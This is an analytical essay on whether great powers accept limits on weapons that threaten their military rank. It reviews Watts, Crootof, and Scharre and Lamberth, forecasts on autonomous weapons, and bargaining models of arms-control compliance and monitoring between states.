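# Do Great Powers Accept Limits on Weapons That Threaten Their Military Position? The Historical Record and the Case of AI

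## What it means for a weapon to threaten the military hierarchy

Arms control is any agreed restraint on developing, making, holding, spreading or using a weapon. Rulers and governments have tried it for centuries, on weapons as different as poison, the crossbow, the battleship and the nuclear missile, with very mixed results. Some of these weapons threatened to change which states were strongest, which both created demand for limits and made them harder to agree on. The strongest state has the most to lose from such a change, so it has good reason to want limits. The states that would rise have equally good reason to refuse, and an agreement usually needs their consent too.

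In October 1805 the American inventor Robert Fulton blew up a 200-ton brig, the *Dorothea*, off the English coast to persuade the British prime minister, William Pitt, to take up his invention. He used an underwater charge containing 180 pounds of gunpowder, which he called a torpedo. According to Fulton, in *Torpedo War, and Submarine Explosions* (1810), the admiral Earl St Vincent called Pitt the greatest fool who ever existed. The admiral reasoned that those who commanded the seas did not want this kind of war and would lose their command if it worked. In the same pamphlet, Fulton offered the weapon to the United States, which had 167 gunboats and few large warships, and invited Congress to compare the cost of a frigate with that of torpedo boats. Fulton was selling the weapon and the remark made it look good, so its wording deserves some caution, but the reasoning is sound whoever first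 put it that way.

### Great powers and their ranking

Political scientists disagree about how strong a state must be to count as a great power. Lind's *Back to Bipolarity* (2024) compares several definitions. John Mearsheimer requires enough forces to put up a serious fight in an all-out conventional war against the most powerful state. Nuno Monteiro sets a higher standard, the ability to sustain operations unaided in another region of the world at a level similar to the most powerful state's. Jack Levy's definition includes recognition. According to Stuster's *Who Are You Calling a Great Power?* (2023), Levy's great powers are concerned with the order of the whole system, and their peers treat them as rough equals in negotiations and alliances.

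Lind tries to avoid the dispute by measuring the strength of states that historians already accept as great powers between 1820 and 1990. The middle half of them had economies between 17 and 45 percent the size of the leading state's. The Soviet Union, which kept the United States in an exhausting competition for decades, peaked at about 44 percent. So a state can be a serious rival with an economy less than half the size of the leader's. By Lind's measures, the world now has two great powers, the United States and China. Russia comes close to the economic threshold but falls far short on military spending.

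For arms control, it makes more sense to define a great power as a state whose military strength others across the whole system must reckon with, and whose refusal to join an arms agreement can make it ineffective. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof doubts that anyone could call a ban successful if nearly every country ratified it but the states that build the weapon stayed out. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) adopt her point in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a review of past attempts to limit weapons. On this definition, Russia is a great power whatever its budget, because its nuclear arsenal concerns every state and a general nuclear agreement would mean little without Russia.

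The military hierarchy is the ranking of states by military strength at a given time. Existing measures of it are poor. Scholars usually compare military spending and troop numbers, though Lind reports that they themselves warn that neither figure captures technology or skill in battle. One widely used index, built from six demographic, economic and military indicators, showed the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s, just when Soviet technology was falling behind. These measures can miss the effect of a new weapon, which may change which state would win a war while spending and troop numbers stay the same.

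### Disruptiveness and what it is not

Disruptiveness is a weapon's capacity to change who ranks above whom. The term comes from the legal scholar Sean Watts, whose *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015) lists it among six traits that affect whether states will accept limits on a weapon. He uses it to cover both social upheaval and the displacement of dominant states.

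Whether a new weapon threatens the military hierarchy depends heavily on who can use it well. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the aircraft carrier as an example. Britain invented it, but the Royal Navy was committed to the battleship and at first valued carriers mainly for aircraft that could act as spotters for battleships. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and saw that carrier aircraft could strike on their own. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. On this account, the leading state is in most danger when using the new weapon well would mean demoting the service or officers on whom its lead has rested.

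A weapon's effect on the hierarchy also depends on how fast it spreads. Stealth technology is expensive and complex and has no civilian market, so few states can copy it and the first to have it keeps an edge. Railways moved armies faster than anything before them, but they also had commercial uses, and so many countries built dense networks that a lead was hard to keep. Even when a technology spread quickly, the ranking could shift for a while. Every country in mid-nineteenth-century Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them. A weapon's effect can also reverse as it spreads. Horowitz notes that the machine gun helped attackers when only one side had it, but helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War once both sides did.

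How much a weapon disrupts the military hierarchy therefore depends as much on the existing ranking and the states that might adopt the weapon as on the hardware. Diplomats discussing a limit on a new weapon mostly rely on forecasts of its effects.

A weapon may have several other properties that are easy to mistake for disruptiveness. The closest is effectiveness, which Watts treats as a separate trait. His example of incendiary weapons supports the distinction, because they reach soldiers inside fortifications better than almost any other weapon, yet it would be hard to name a state that rose in the military ranking by owning them. Destructiveness is also distinct, since either property can occur without the other. If the United States and the Soviet Union had each added a thousand warheads to a large arsenal, a war between them would have been worse, but their ranking would have stayed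 much the same. The telegraph, by contrast, helped Prussia rise although it destroyed nothing.

A weapon can be cruel or new without threatening the military hierarchy. In the First World War, some German troops carried a saw-edged bayonet, meant for cutting wood, that reportedly caused terrible wounds. Scharre and Lamberth recount that Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any soldier found with one. The withdrawal weakened no army. Lasers designed to blind people permanently were so new in the 1990s that states prohibited their use before anyone had deployed them, and no state's military rank depended on the outcome.

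The remaining danger is that a weapon encourages a first strike. If two equally strong rivals both have fast, accurate missiles that could destroy the other's missiles on the ground, each has a reason to fire first in a crisis, before it loses the chance. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) describes how this worry came to dominate Cold War thinking about arms control. The worry was one reason to limit intermediate-range missiles, whether or not they made either superpower stronger than the other.

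Scharre and Lamberth group cruelty, indiscriminate effects, instability and disruption together as a weapon's "perceived horribleness", which they weigh against its military value. That is a reasonable way to ask why states want limits in general, but it obscures the question of rank. Unlike the cruelty of a bayonet, from which nobody gains much, a change in the military ranking benefits whoever moves up.

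### Whose position the weapon threatens

It matters a good deal whose position a weapon threatens. Crossbows and early firearms threatened the armoured nobility, a ruling class within a society, more than they threatened any particular kingdom. Nobles on all sides shared an interest in keeping such weapons from commoners, but each ruler also wanted to win the next battle. Poison is a borderline case. It endangered rulers personally, through assassination, and Watts observes that it disrupted politics but had little effect on open combat.

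The submarine threatened one leading power, Britain, which depended on its surface fleet more than any other country did. Britain therefore wanted a ban most, and weaker navies had little reason to want one.

Battleships in the 1920s and missile defences in the 1960s threatened the balance between rivals. Each feared that the other would pull ahead, and each had something to offer in return for the other's restraint. Such rivals are better placed to bargain than Britain was, because neither has to give up a gain that it alone expects.

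The spread of nuclear weapons to more states threatens the great powers as a group. A small country with a few warheads might hold off an opponent that would otherwise defeat it easily. Even great powers that are bitter rivals can agree that this should not happen, and they can reward or pressure the weaker states that would benefit.

Some weapons, such as exploding bullets and blinding lasers, don't threaten any state's military rank, so they serve as a comparison. If states readily limit these weapons but resist limits on disruptive ones, disruptiveness is plausibly part of the reason. But weapons that don't threaten rank tend to be less useful, which may also explain why states limit them.

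The categories apply to threats rather than weapons, because one weapon can pose several threats. Nuclear arms threatened both the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union and the lead that the two held over everyone else, and the superpowers negotiated different agreements for each problem. Each threat is classified by how governments saw it at the time. The delegates who wrote rules for balloons in 1899, for example, could not know how aircraft would develop.

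### Kinds of limit, and what counts as success

| Kind of limit | What it restrains | What it leaves free | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use rule | How, or against whom, a state may use a weapon in war | Possession | Geneva Gas Protocol, 1925 |
| Ban on possession | Making and stockpiling | The underlying technology | Landmine treaty, 1997 |
| Numerical cap | Quantities held in peacetime | Possession up to the cap | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 |
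| Nonproliferation | Acquisition by further states | The arsenals of states that already have the weapon | Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, 1968 |
| Tacit restraint | Whatever rivals refrain from without a text | Everything, formally | US and Soviet restraint on anti-satellite weapons |

Different kinds of limits affect the military ranking differently. A rule on use leaves every arsenal intact, so a state that fears the weapon gets only a promise about how it will be used in wartime, when the temptation to break promises is greatest. An effective ban on possession would remove the weapon from the ranking. A cap can formalize the ranking as a ratio, as the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty did by allowing the United States ten tons of battleships for every six allowed to Japan. Nonproliferation preserves the gap between states that have the weapon and those that do not.

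Scharre and Lamberth consider arms control successful when states actually show restraint in developing, building, deploying or using weapons. They find that whether an agreement is legally binding has little or no bearing on its success, so signatures are a poor measure of it. States broke binding rules when they used gas in the First World War and bombed undefended cities in the Second. But they have largely kept to the Australia Group, an informal arrangement begun in 1985 to control exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Success can also be partial or temporary.

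A treaty changes a state's behaviour only if the state would have acted differently without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, a reply to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties without much enforcement. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She counts few mistakes at concerts both in her own district, which has lost three quarters of its rehearsals, and in a district that cut none, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break, so their compliance may not show that the treaties changed what they did.

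Downs and colleagues measure how demanding a treaty is by its depth, the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements are harder to sustain because states gain more by cheating. In their model of two states with tariffs of 100 percent, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, while even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of much more than 37 percent. The figures are specific to that model, but the reasoning also applies to weapons. Perfect compliance with a ban on a weapon that nobody wanted is weak evidence that great powers will give up one they do want. An agreement that was sometimes violated but stopped a large building programme may be the greater achievement.

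Depth is hard to estimate because no one can observe what states would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at signing, or the trend just before it, as the baseline. For weapons, that means looking at what states were building or planning when they agreed to stop.

### Wanting a limit and getting one

A state's motive for seeking a limit is separate from its chance of getting one. Maurer distinguishes three motives. Some people want disarmament, to shrink the military establishments that they blame for war. Others want stability, to remove the incentive to strike first. The third motive is advantage, which covers a leading state that fears for its rank and tries to restrict the weapons that would help its challengers most. Maurer stresses that successful agreements have often served several purposes together, so the text of a treaty rarely reveals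 why a government wanted it. He reports that American leaders during the Cold War privately judged proposals by the relative advantage each side would get. He also records the sceptical view that arms talks only ratify the existing military balance. If the sceptics are right, even a treaty with many numerical limits may be shallow.

A limit's chance of success depends partly on factors that have little to do with military rank. Scharre and Lamberth list the clarity of the rule, whether states can comply with it in practice, whether they can check on one another, and how many of them have to agree. A limit may fail for any of these reasons even if the great powers sincerely want it. Scharre and Lamberth also describe desirability as a balance between a state's wish to keep a weapon and its wish to deny it to adversaries. That balance has to be judged for each state separately, because it will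 differ from state to state when a weapon is disruptive. Britain's proposals to outlaw the submarine came to nothing, but they show that one great power was willing to accept a limit. The refusals are evidence about the other great powers.

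## The argument that disruptive weapons resist regulation

In a 2015 article, Watts tries to explain why states accept some weapons rules quickly and reject others for decades. He claims that weapons that threaten to displace dominant states nearly always escape legal control. Britain's failure to outlaw the submarine is one of the four cases he uses to support this claim.

The law of war forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, or that depend on treachery. Watts thinks these principles are still the best guide to which weapons states will restrict, but too vague to settle most cases. He therefore examined the history of thirteen kinds of weapon, from poison to nuclear arms, looking for properties of the weapons that were associated with the success or failure of attempts to regulate them. He calls a weapon "regulation-resistant" if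 states tend to refuse limits on it and "regulation-tolerant" if they tend to accept them.

### Six traits

| Trait | Which way it points | Watts's main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Effective weapons resist limits; weak ones tolerate them | States refused specific rules on nuclear weapons but banned chemical and biological ones |
| Novelty | Mixed | States restricted gas and bombing from balloons early, but not submarines |
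| Deployment | Weapons already in wide use resist bans; undeployed ones are more tolerant | No state had fielded blinding lasers when the ban came |
| Medical compatibility | Weapons resist limits if field hospitals can treat their wounds | States banned fragments that X-rays cannot detect, but not ordinary bullets |
| Disruptiveness | Disruptive weapons resist limits | Crossbows, firearms, submarines, nuclear weapons |
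| Notoriety | Weapons with a bad public reputation tolerate limits | Campaigners turned opinion against landmines and cluster munitions |

Watts suggests that effectiveness may matter most. He divides it into access (the ability to reach enemies that other weapons cannot) and dominance (the ability to win battles or whole wars). Nuclear weapons are his main example of dominance, and he expects any new weapon with similar war-winning power to be just as hard to limit. By contrast, experience in the First World War suggested that gas would not win wars, so states gave up little when they renounced it.

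Novelty is the least useful trait for predicting whether a weapon will be regulated. Watts borrows the historian Robert O'Connell's idea that soldiers accept weapons that developed from familiar ones, as the missile did from catapult shot, and distrust weapons that did not. Soldiers' preferences mattered when officers sat on the committees that drafted treaties. But early distrust of the submarine never produced a ban, and Watts finds that governments now mostly wait to see what a new weapon can do.

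The same weapon can have some traits that favor regulation and others that work against it. Armies held many landmines when campaigns against them began around 1970, and both wide deployment and military usefulness should have protected the weapon from a ban. But persistent lobbying made landmines notorious, and by 1997 many states were ready to ban them, though the United States, Russia and China did not join. Watts concludes that the outcome depends on the balance of traits, but he doesn't say how much weight each one carries.

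### From disruption to resistance

The argument about disruptiveness takes up little more than a page of the article. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. States that owe their rank to existing weapons use law, among other means, to keep others from acquiring weapons that would displace them.
2. The states that stand to gain from the new weapon do not comply.
3. The weapon reaches the battlefield anyway.

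Watts doesn't state the second premise outright, but without it he can't explain why the dominant states' efforts fail. He concludes that a weapon's potential for social or military disruption is an especially strong sign that it will resist regulation.

He first cites the medieval Church's ban on the crossbow, which he reads as an attempt to protect mounted nobles. He then turns to failed efforts to restrict firearms and submarines. He ends with nuclear weapons, which he considers perhaps the most disruptive of all because they can make almost any conventional force marginal.

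Poison doesn't fit the argument, because the ban on it is among the oldest and best respected. Watts replies that poison disrupted politics more than warfare, so it may not weaken the theory much. But his conclusion covers social as well as military disruption. If only military disruption counts, the crossbow, which threatened knights more than kingdoms, also becomes weaker evidence for the theory.

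Watts also concedes that a weapon may resist a ban and still tolerate rules on how armies use it. The early declarations against dropping explosives from the air did not hold, for example, and lawmakers turned to regulating which targets aircraft could attack. He further accepts that politics, culture, religion, timing and even the personalities involved may outweigh anything about the weapon itself. This second concession matters more for disruptiveness than for the other traits. Judging whether a weapon threatens the military hierarchy requires knowing who is at the top of it and who could use the weapon, while judging the wounds a weapon causes does not.

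### Accounts that omit disruptiveness or reverse it

Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, asks a narrower question, which is what makes a ban succeed. By success she means that states both enact the ban and use the weapon less because of it. She compares nine classes of weapon and warfare, and finds eight factors that seem to help:

- The weapon causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.
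- It is inherently indiscriminate.
- It is ineffective.
- Armies can achieve the same objective by other means.
- The prohibition is clear and narrow.
- Earlier rules cover the same weapon or a similar one.
- The public and civil society groups are concerned about it.
- Enough states are committed to the ban, including those that matter most.

Crootof has doubts about the first two factors. Campaigners call nearly every weapon cruel or indiscriminate, governments disagree in good faith about such claims, and near-universal recognition that nuclear weapons are indiscriminate has not produced a ban on them. The pattern is clearer among failed bans, most of which concerned weapons that were extremely effective and did something nothing else could at the time. The ban on blinding lasers avoided this problem because armies could still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily.

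Crootof does not include disruptiveness among her factors. She mentions military rank in her account of Britain and the submarine but draws no general lesson from it. Disruptiveness could have come up in her discussion of states' commitment, which she calls the best indicator of success because no ban can exist without it. That is true, but it comes close to restating the outcome. It leaves open why some states commit and others refuse, and a threat to the military ranking is one possible reason.

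Scharre and Lamberth count disruptiveness as part of the perceived horribleness that makes a limit desirable. In their scheme, arms control has the best chance when it is both desirable and feasible, and a weapon's military value influences desirability the most. A disruptive weapon can therefore be a good candidate for arms control in principle, but efforts to limit it can still fail because rivals value it too highly or because the limit is impractical.

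Scharre and Lamberth add that mutual restraint in war depends more on fear of retaliation than on law. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could respond with gas. This suggests, although they do not develop the point, that disruptive weapons are particularly hard to restrain, because if a weapon helps one side far more than the other, a threat to reply in kind deters only the side it helps less.

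Their appendix lists 44 past attempts at arms control, with a motive and a result for each. Four have the motive "retain political control", the category closest to disruptiveness. A ban on crossbows failed, and a limit on gun ownership in Tudor England was short-lived. But Japan's restrictions on firearms lasted about 250 years, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an informal 1996 agreement to restrict arms exports, has had some success. These mixed results differ sharply from the near-uniform failure that Watts describes.

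The mixed record depends heavily on how Scharre and Lamberth assigned motives. They concede that the popes who banned the crossbow gave no reason. They also classify the campaigns against submarines as attempts to protect civilians, but Watts treats the submarine as a threat to British naval supremacy. If the two submarine entries, both failures, were classified as political control instead, three of that category's six cases would be outright failures, and its only lasting success would be a government's restriction on its own subjects.

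Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy (2021), in *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law*, go further and treat the trait as favoring regulation. Citing Watts, they write that strong military powers have historically been willing to accept rules on weapons that threaten their position. This is a misleading summary of Watts because it includes his claim that dominant states seek limits but omits his claim that the limits fail. It is more defensible as a statement about what dominant states want.

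Reeves and colleagues also raise a possibility that Watts does not consider. If all the major powers built autonomous weapons, the ranking among them might barely change, but small states or armed groups with the same weapons could upset it. They think this danger might make states more willing to restrict sales and transfers, so the likely response to a disruptive weapon would depend on whom it threatens.

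Much of the disagreement arises because the sources measure different things. Watts asks whether limits hold, while Scharre and Lamberth treat disruption as one of the reasons states seek limits. A weapon's disruptiveness could easily lead states to propose more limits than usual and also cause most of those proposals to fail.

### Do the premises hold?

Dominant states do not always try to outlaw a weapon that could overturn the military hierarchy. Of Watts's four cases, only the submarine is a clear example of a dominant state trying to do so. A Church council banned the crossbow before the modern system of states existed. The firearms limits that Scharre and Lamberth describe were orders that rulers gave their own subjects.

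The leading military powers themselves resisted regulation of nuclear weapons. Watts recounts that nuclear states were briefly interested in international stewardship of nuclear materials, but then opposed specific rules on the use of nuclear weapons in war. They kept these weapons out of the 1949 Geneva Conventions and later insisted that the 1977 additions to those conventions did not apply to them. Several of their allies without nuclear weapons took the same view because they relied on those arsenals for protection.

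A defender of Watts could reply that the submarine and the nuclear weapon both escaped legal control, regardless of which states refused to accept limits. That supports his conclusion but not his reason for it. A leading state wants a new weapon banned if its lead depends on older weapons, but wants to keep the new weapon if its lead depends on having it. Anyone forecasting whether a future weapon will be regulated would need to know which of these describes the leading state.

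Watts also assumes that states which stand to gain will refuse or cheat. This is plausible and fits the finding by Downs and colleagues that agreements are harder to sustain when they demand more. But a state may give up a possible rise in rank for something it values more, or because stronger states press it to. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons had 190 parties by 2015, and Scharre and Lamberth credit it with ending or containing the nuclear ambitions of South Korea and South Africa, among others. In support of Watts, India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea left. The assumption therefore holds for only some of the states that would gain, and Watts offers no way to identify which ones.

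The use of disruptive weapons in battle is probably weak evidence about whether they can be regulated. Armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, despite an 1899 declaration against gas-filled projectiles. Watts nevertheless treats gas as regulation-tolerant, because states agreed on a wider ban in 1925 and largely kept to it in the next war. By that standard, the use of atomic bombs in 1945 shows little about whether states would later accept limits on them.

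The argument also risks hindsight. If a legal limit kept a weapon off the battlefield, the weapon could not upset the military hierarchy, and historians might not count it as disruptive. The claim that disruptive weapons nearly always reach the battlefield would then be true partly because of how the weapons were selected. Watts can avoid this problem by classing weapons according to what people feared at the time, and he does speak of a weapon's potential for disruption. But all four of his examples are weapons that came into use. To test the claim properly, he would also need to look for weapons that governments feared but never used.

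### Is disruptiveness just effectiveness?

Every weapon on Watts's disruptive list is also effective. He describes the most effective weapons as game changers that tip the balance towards whoever has them, which is close to his account of disruption, and nuclear weapons are his best example of both. A sceptic could therefore explain why bans fail almost as well without disruptiveness. Crootof, for example, argues that they fail because the weapons are effective and irreplaceable. No case can isolate the effect of disruptiveness, because an ineffective weapon cannot change the ranking of states.

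The best reply is that effectiveness and disruptiveness give different reasons to expect a state to refuse limits. If only effectiveness mattered, every state able to build a weapon should want to keep it. But Britain could build submarines and repeatedly tried to outlaw them, because they would help its rivals more than itself. So disruptiveness seems to add information about how unevenly a weapon's benefits fall. If an effective weapon helps every state equally, most states should be reluctant to limit it, while one that helps weaker states more should divide the strongest state from its challengers.

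That makes disruptiveness a separate idea, but it doesn't show that disruptiveness causes limits to fail. Testing that would require comparing similarly effective weapons, only some of which threaten the military ranking of states. The closest case in Watts's survey is incendiary weapons, which are effective but don't threaten any state's rank. States agreed to restrict their use in areas where civilians are concentrated, but left them lawful against soldiers. States may therefore resist banning a weapon because it is effective, even if it isn't disruptive, and effectiveness may also explain much of their resistance to limits on disruptive weapons.

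### What the cases leave out

The three accounts differ on how far nuclear weapons have resisted regulation. Watts suggests they may have resisted it more than any other weapon so far. Crootof lists them among the failed bans, though she also describes treaties against testing and proliferation. Scharre and Lamberth rate the treaties limiting the number of weapons as successful and the nonproliferation treaty as generally successful.

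All three are right about what they measured. Watts surveys the law of war, which governs how states may fight, and he mentions nuclear arms control only in passing. He does not count treaties that cap the number of nuclear weapons or stop more states from acquiring them. In his defence, his paper is titled as a study of the law of war, and none of these treaties took nuclear weapons away from the great powers. But a conclusion about the law of war alone cannot establish that disruptive weapons resist limits in general.

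Watts concedes that a weapon may resist a ban but still be open to rules on its use. The nuclear record shows the reverse, since the nuclear powers rejected specific rules on use but accepted ceilings on their own arsenals and barriers to new owners. Ceilings and barriers can preserve the existing military ranking, so a threat to that ranking may influence which kind of limit states accept at least as much as whether they accept one.

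Watts also omits privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to seize enemy merchant vessels. It gave weaker navies a cheap way to hurt Britain, the leading sea power, and most maritime states renounced it in an 1856 declaration. This looks like a disruptive method of war that states agreed to give up, and one missing counterexample matters when a generalisation is based on only four cases. Watts could fairly answer that privateering was a practice and that he studies weapons, but the distinction is not clean, because the later submarine treaties also regulated a practice, attacks on merchant ships.

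A broader problem is that Watts studies only weapons that someone tried to regulate, and Scharre and Lamberth observe that most military technologies never become the subject of arms control. The railways and telegraph that helped Prussia rise, for example, appear on none of the three lists. A survey of legal rules will also miss cases in which rivals held back without a written agreement, such as American and Soviet restraint on anti-satellite weapons. These omissions could bias the result in either direction.

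This selection is reasonable for Watts's purpose. He wants to help governments and campaigners decide where to direct limited diplomatic effort, and past attempts to limit weapons are the relevant evidence for them. Those attempts are less useful for showing whether disruptiveness makes states more or less willing to accept limits. If governments mostly propose limits on weapons that alarm them, and their rivals want those same weapons most, the recorded attempts will be unusually difficult cases.

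Finally, there are too few cases to separate the traits' effects. If each of Watts's six traits were either present or absent, there would be 64 combinations, and thirteen weapons could cover at most thirteen of them. Crootof's eight factors allow 256 combinations, and the comparison covers only nine classes of weapon and warfare. Some traits also tend to occur together, since armies buy effective weapons in large numbers and many weapons with no track record are new. When a ban on an effective, widely deployed and disruptive weapon fails, we cannot tell from the outcome which of the three traits was responsible.

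Watts isn't attempting a statistical analysis, and single cases can still be informative if the records show what governments argued about. He pays particular attention to disagreements at weapons conferences. If a delegate refused a ban on the grounds that it would preserve a rival's supremacy, that would be direct evidence that rank mattered, even in a single case. But his short passage on disruptiveness offers little evidence of that kind. He mostly infers motives from who stood to gain, which cannot rule out the other explanations.

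Because Crootof's scheme does not weight its factors, it can also fit almost any result. An analyst can cite effectiveness when a useful weapon escapes a ban and notoriety when a ban succeeds. Crootof acknowledges that her list is neither exhaustive nor ranked. Scharre and Lamberth face a similar problem. They argue that states showed restraint over gas because its drawbacks outweighed its advantages for most of them, but much of the evidence for that judgement is the restraint itself. The three schemes are useful as lists of factors to check but much less reliable for predicting what states will do.

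### A forecast about autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his own model to them and found signs of both tolerance of and resistance to regulation. He judged resistance more likely, mainly because the weapons' effectiveness was uncertain. He thought states were unlikely to agree soon to a pre-emptive ban, or to a specific rule that enough of them would ratify to make it meaningful.

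The emphasis on uncertainty is a little surprising, because in the 2015 article effective weapons resist limits, ineffective ones tolerate them, and there is no rule for weapons of unknown value. Scharre and Lamberth plausibly suggest that states may be reluctant to give up a weapon before they know what it is worth. The history of gas seems to fit this. States banned gas-filled projectiles in 1899, before they had much experience of them, and abandoned the restraint in the First World War, when gas still seemed as if it might break the stalemate. They kept to the later ban once they knew that gas would not decide a war.

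Crootof had also predicted that a ban on autonomous weapons would probably fail, but for nearly the opposite reason. She argued that armed forces already used such weapons, including defensive systems that react faster than people can, so their value was established. Of her eight factors, only the civil society campaign favoured a ban. Using Watts's traits, Reeves and colleagues likewise thought that regulation might well fail, mainly because they expected the weapons to provide clear military advantages. They thought the weapons' notoriety favoured regulation, citing a 2018 poll in which 61 percent of respondents across 26 countries opposed them. But they cautioned that American support rises when people learn that the weapons would protect American troops.

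The agreement between these forecasts is weaker evidence than it appears, because they rest on different assumptions. Two treat the weapons as valuable and the third treats their value as unknown, so at least one probably reached its conclusion for the wrong reason. The shared prediction depends little on the weapons' disruptiveness, and where Reeves and colleagues did consider disruptiveness, they found that it gave states a reason to agree on limits to sales and transfers. They also warn that Watts drew mostly on attempts to ban a single weapon outright, whereas autonomous weapons include aircraft, missile defences and drones, and the most likely agreement is a set of rules on their use.

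## When a state that would gain from a weapon can still agree to give it up

Watts must assume that states which stand to rise through a new weapon will refuse to give it up. Bargaining theorists doubt that the prospect of a gain can explain a refusal. Building weapons is expensive and may lead to war, so two rivals could in principle agree now on the outcome that arming would bring and avoid the expense and the risk of war. On this view, rivals fail to agree because they cannot trust or check on each other, whether or not the weapon threatens anyone's rank.

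### A worked example

Suppose a leader and a challenger are dividing something worth 100, such as territory or influence, according to their military strength. Without a new weapon, the leader holds 70 and the challenger 30. If both adopt the weapon, they become equally strong and hold 50 each. Adopting it costs each side 8, so each ends up with 42.

A ban would save 16 in total, but without a payment the challenger would have 30 instead of 42, so it will refuse unless the leader pays it at least 12. The leader keeps 70 under a ban and only 42 without one, so it will pay up to 28. Any payment between 12 and 28 makes both better off. For example, a payment of 20 would give each 50.

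Now suppose the weapon is more disruptive, and the challenger would hold 60 once both states had it. After costs, the challenger would get 52 and the leader 32. The challenger now needs at least 22 in compensation to accept a ban, and the leader will offer up to 38. The gap is still 16, because it equals the combined cost of the weapon. A greater threat to the military hierarchy therefore raises the compensation needed for a ban but leaves the same room for a deal.

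The example rests on several assumptions:

- Both states know all the figures. They care about the average amount they can expect, not about risk or about rank for its own sake.
- The leader can pay any amount, and the payment does not change either side's military strength.
- No third state matters, and both sides would adopt the weapon if there were no ban.
- Only the challenger can cheat. If it alone has the weapon, it holds 60 of the 100.
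- A cheater who escapes detection keeps the payment. If the leader detects cheating, it withholds the payment and adopts the weapon in time to bring both sides back to 42.
- Monitoring is free and reveals nothing except whether the challenger is cheating.

### The temptation to cheat

Set the payment at 20. A challenger that complies gets 50. One that cheats in secret gets 72, which is its share of 60 plus the payment of 20, minus the weapon's cost of 8. A challenger caught cheating gets 42. If *p* is the chance of detection, complying is at least as good as cheating when

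72(1 − *p*) + 42*p* ≤ 50,

which requires a detection chance of at least 22/30, or about 73 percent.

The more the leader pays, the weaker its monitoring can be, because the challenger has more to lose if it is caught. With a payment of 28, the most the leader will offer, a 58 percent chance of detection is enough. With a payment of 12, detection has to be certain, since the challenger gets 42 whether it complies or is caught. If the chance of detection is below 58 percent, no payment the leader is willing to make will secure the ban.

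The weapon's disruptiveness affects the required chance of detection more than it affected the required payment. If sole possession of the weapon gave the challenger 80 instead of 60, the detection chance needed at a payment of 20 would rise from 73 to 84 percent. A state gains more by cheating when the weapon could overturn the ranking, so a ban on such a weapon needs closer monitoring.

### When nobody trusts the promise to pay

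So far the challenger has believed the leader's promise to pay. But once the challenger has given up the weapon for good, the leader can keep 70 by not paying. If the challenger foresees this, it expects to end up with 30 and refuses the ban. It would accept only if it saw at least a 60 percent chance of receiving the 20. Even if it puts the chance at 80 percent, the detection rate needed to deter it from cheating rises from 73 to about 85 percent, because it now expects to gain less by complying.

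If the challenger received the 20 in advance, no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating. Even if the leader caught it, the challenger would keep the 20 and end up with 62, which is more than the 50 it gets by complying.

Instalments work better. Suppose all the figures, including the cost of the weapon, apply every year. A leader that skips a payment gains 20 this year, but the challenger then adopts the weapon and the leader gets 42 instead of 50 in every later year. The leader will keep paying if it values next year's outcome at least about 71 percent as much as this year's. This works only while the challenger can still go back to the weapon. If the challenger dismantles its factories, it can no longer respond to a missed payment that way, but keeping them lets it cheat more quickly.

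### Showing enough without showing too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman build a formal model of this kind of bargain. To show the cost of failing to reach agreements, they note that the world spent about $2.7 trillion, or 2.2 percent of its output, on its armed forces in 2016. They consider fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for the lack of agreements, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let in foreign inspectors. They ask why states so often refuse inspections.

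In their model, two states bargain repeatedly over disputed issues. In each round, one of them can secretly invest in arms, with some chance of success, and can choose whether to open itself to monitoring. The other can offer better terms as a reward for restraint, or it can respond to arming with a costly action such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If the first state stays closed, the second has to rely on spies and satellites. A deal is then possible only if

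δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. It depends on the chance λ that one round of investment succeeds, the gap between what a newly armed state could win in a conflict (*W*) and what it would get as punishment (*V*), and the cost of investing (*k*). The left-hand side is the reward that a cheater puts at risk. The deal saves *S* in total, and the cheater loses its share if the new weapon appears or if the other side detects a failed attempt, which it does with probability τ. The factor δ measures how much states value the next round compared with this one.

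Inspections can raise the chance of detecting cheating when spies and satellites are not good enough. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible. If monitoring were perfect, cheating would leave both sides where they would have been without a deal, so neither would take a military risk by signing. This result is the strongest statement of the rival explanation, because it means that even an extremely disruptive weapon does not rule out an agreement.

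Real inspectors see other things too, including the layout of bases and the weaknesses of an army. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to assure one side that the other is complying, but not so much that the first side would do better by attacking. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

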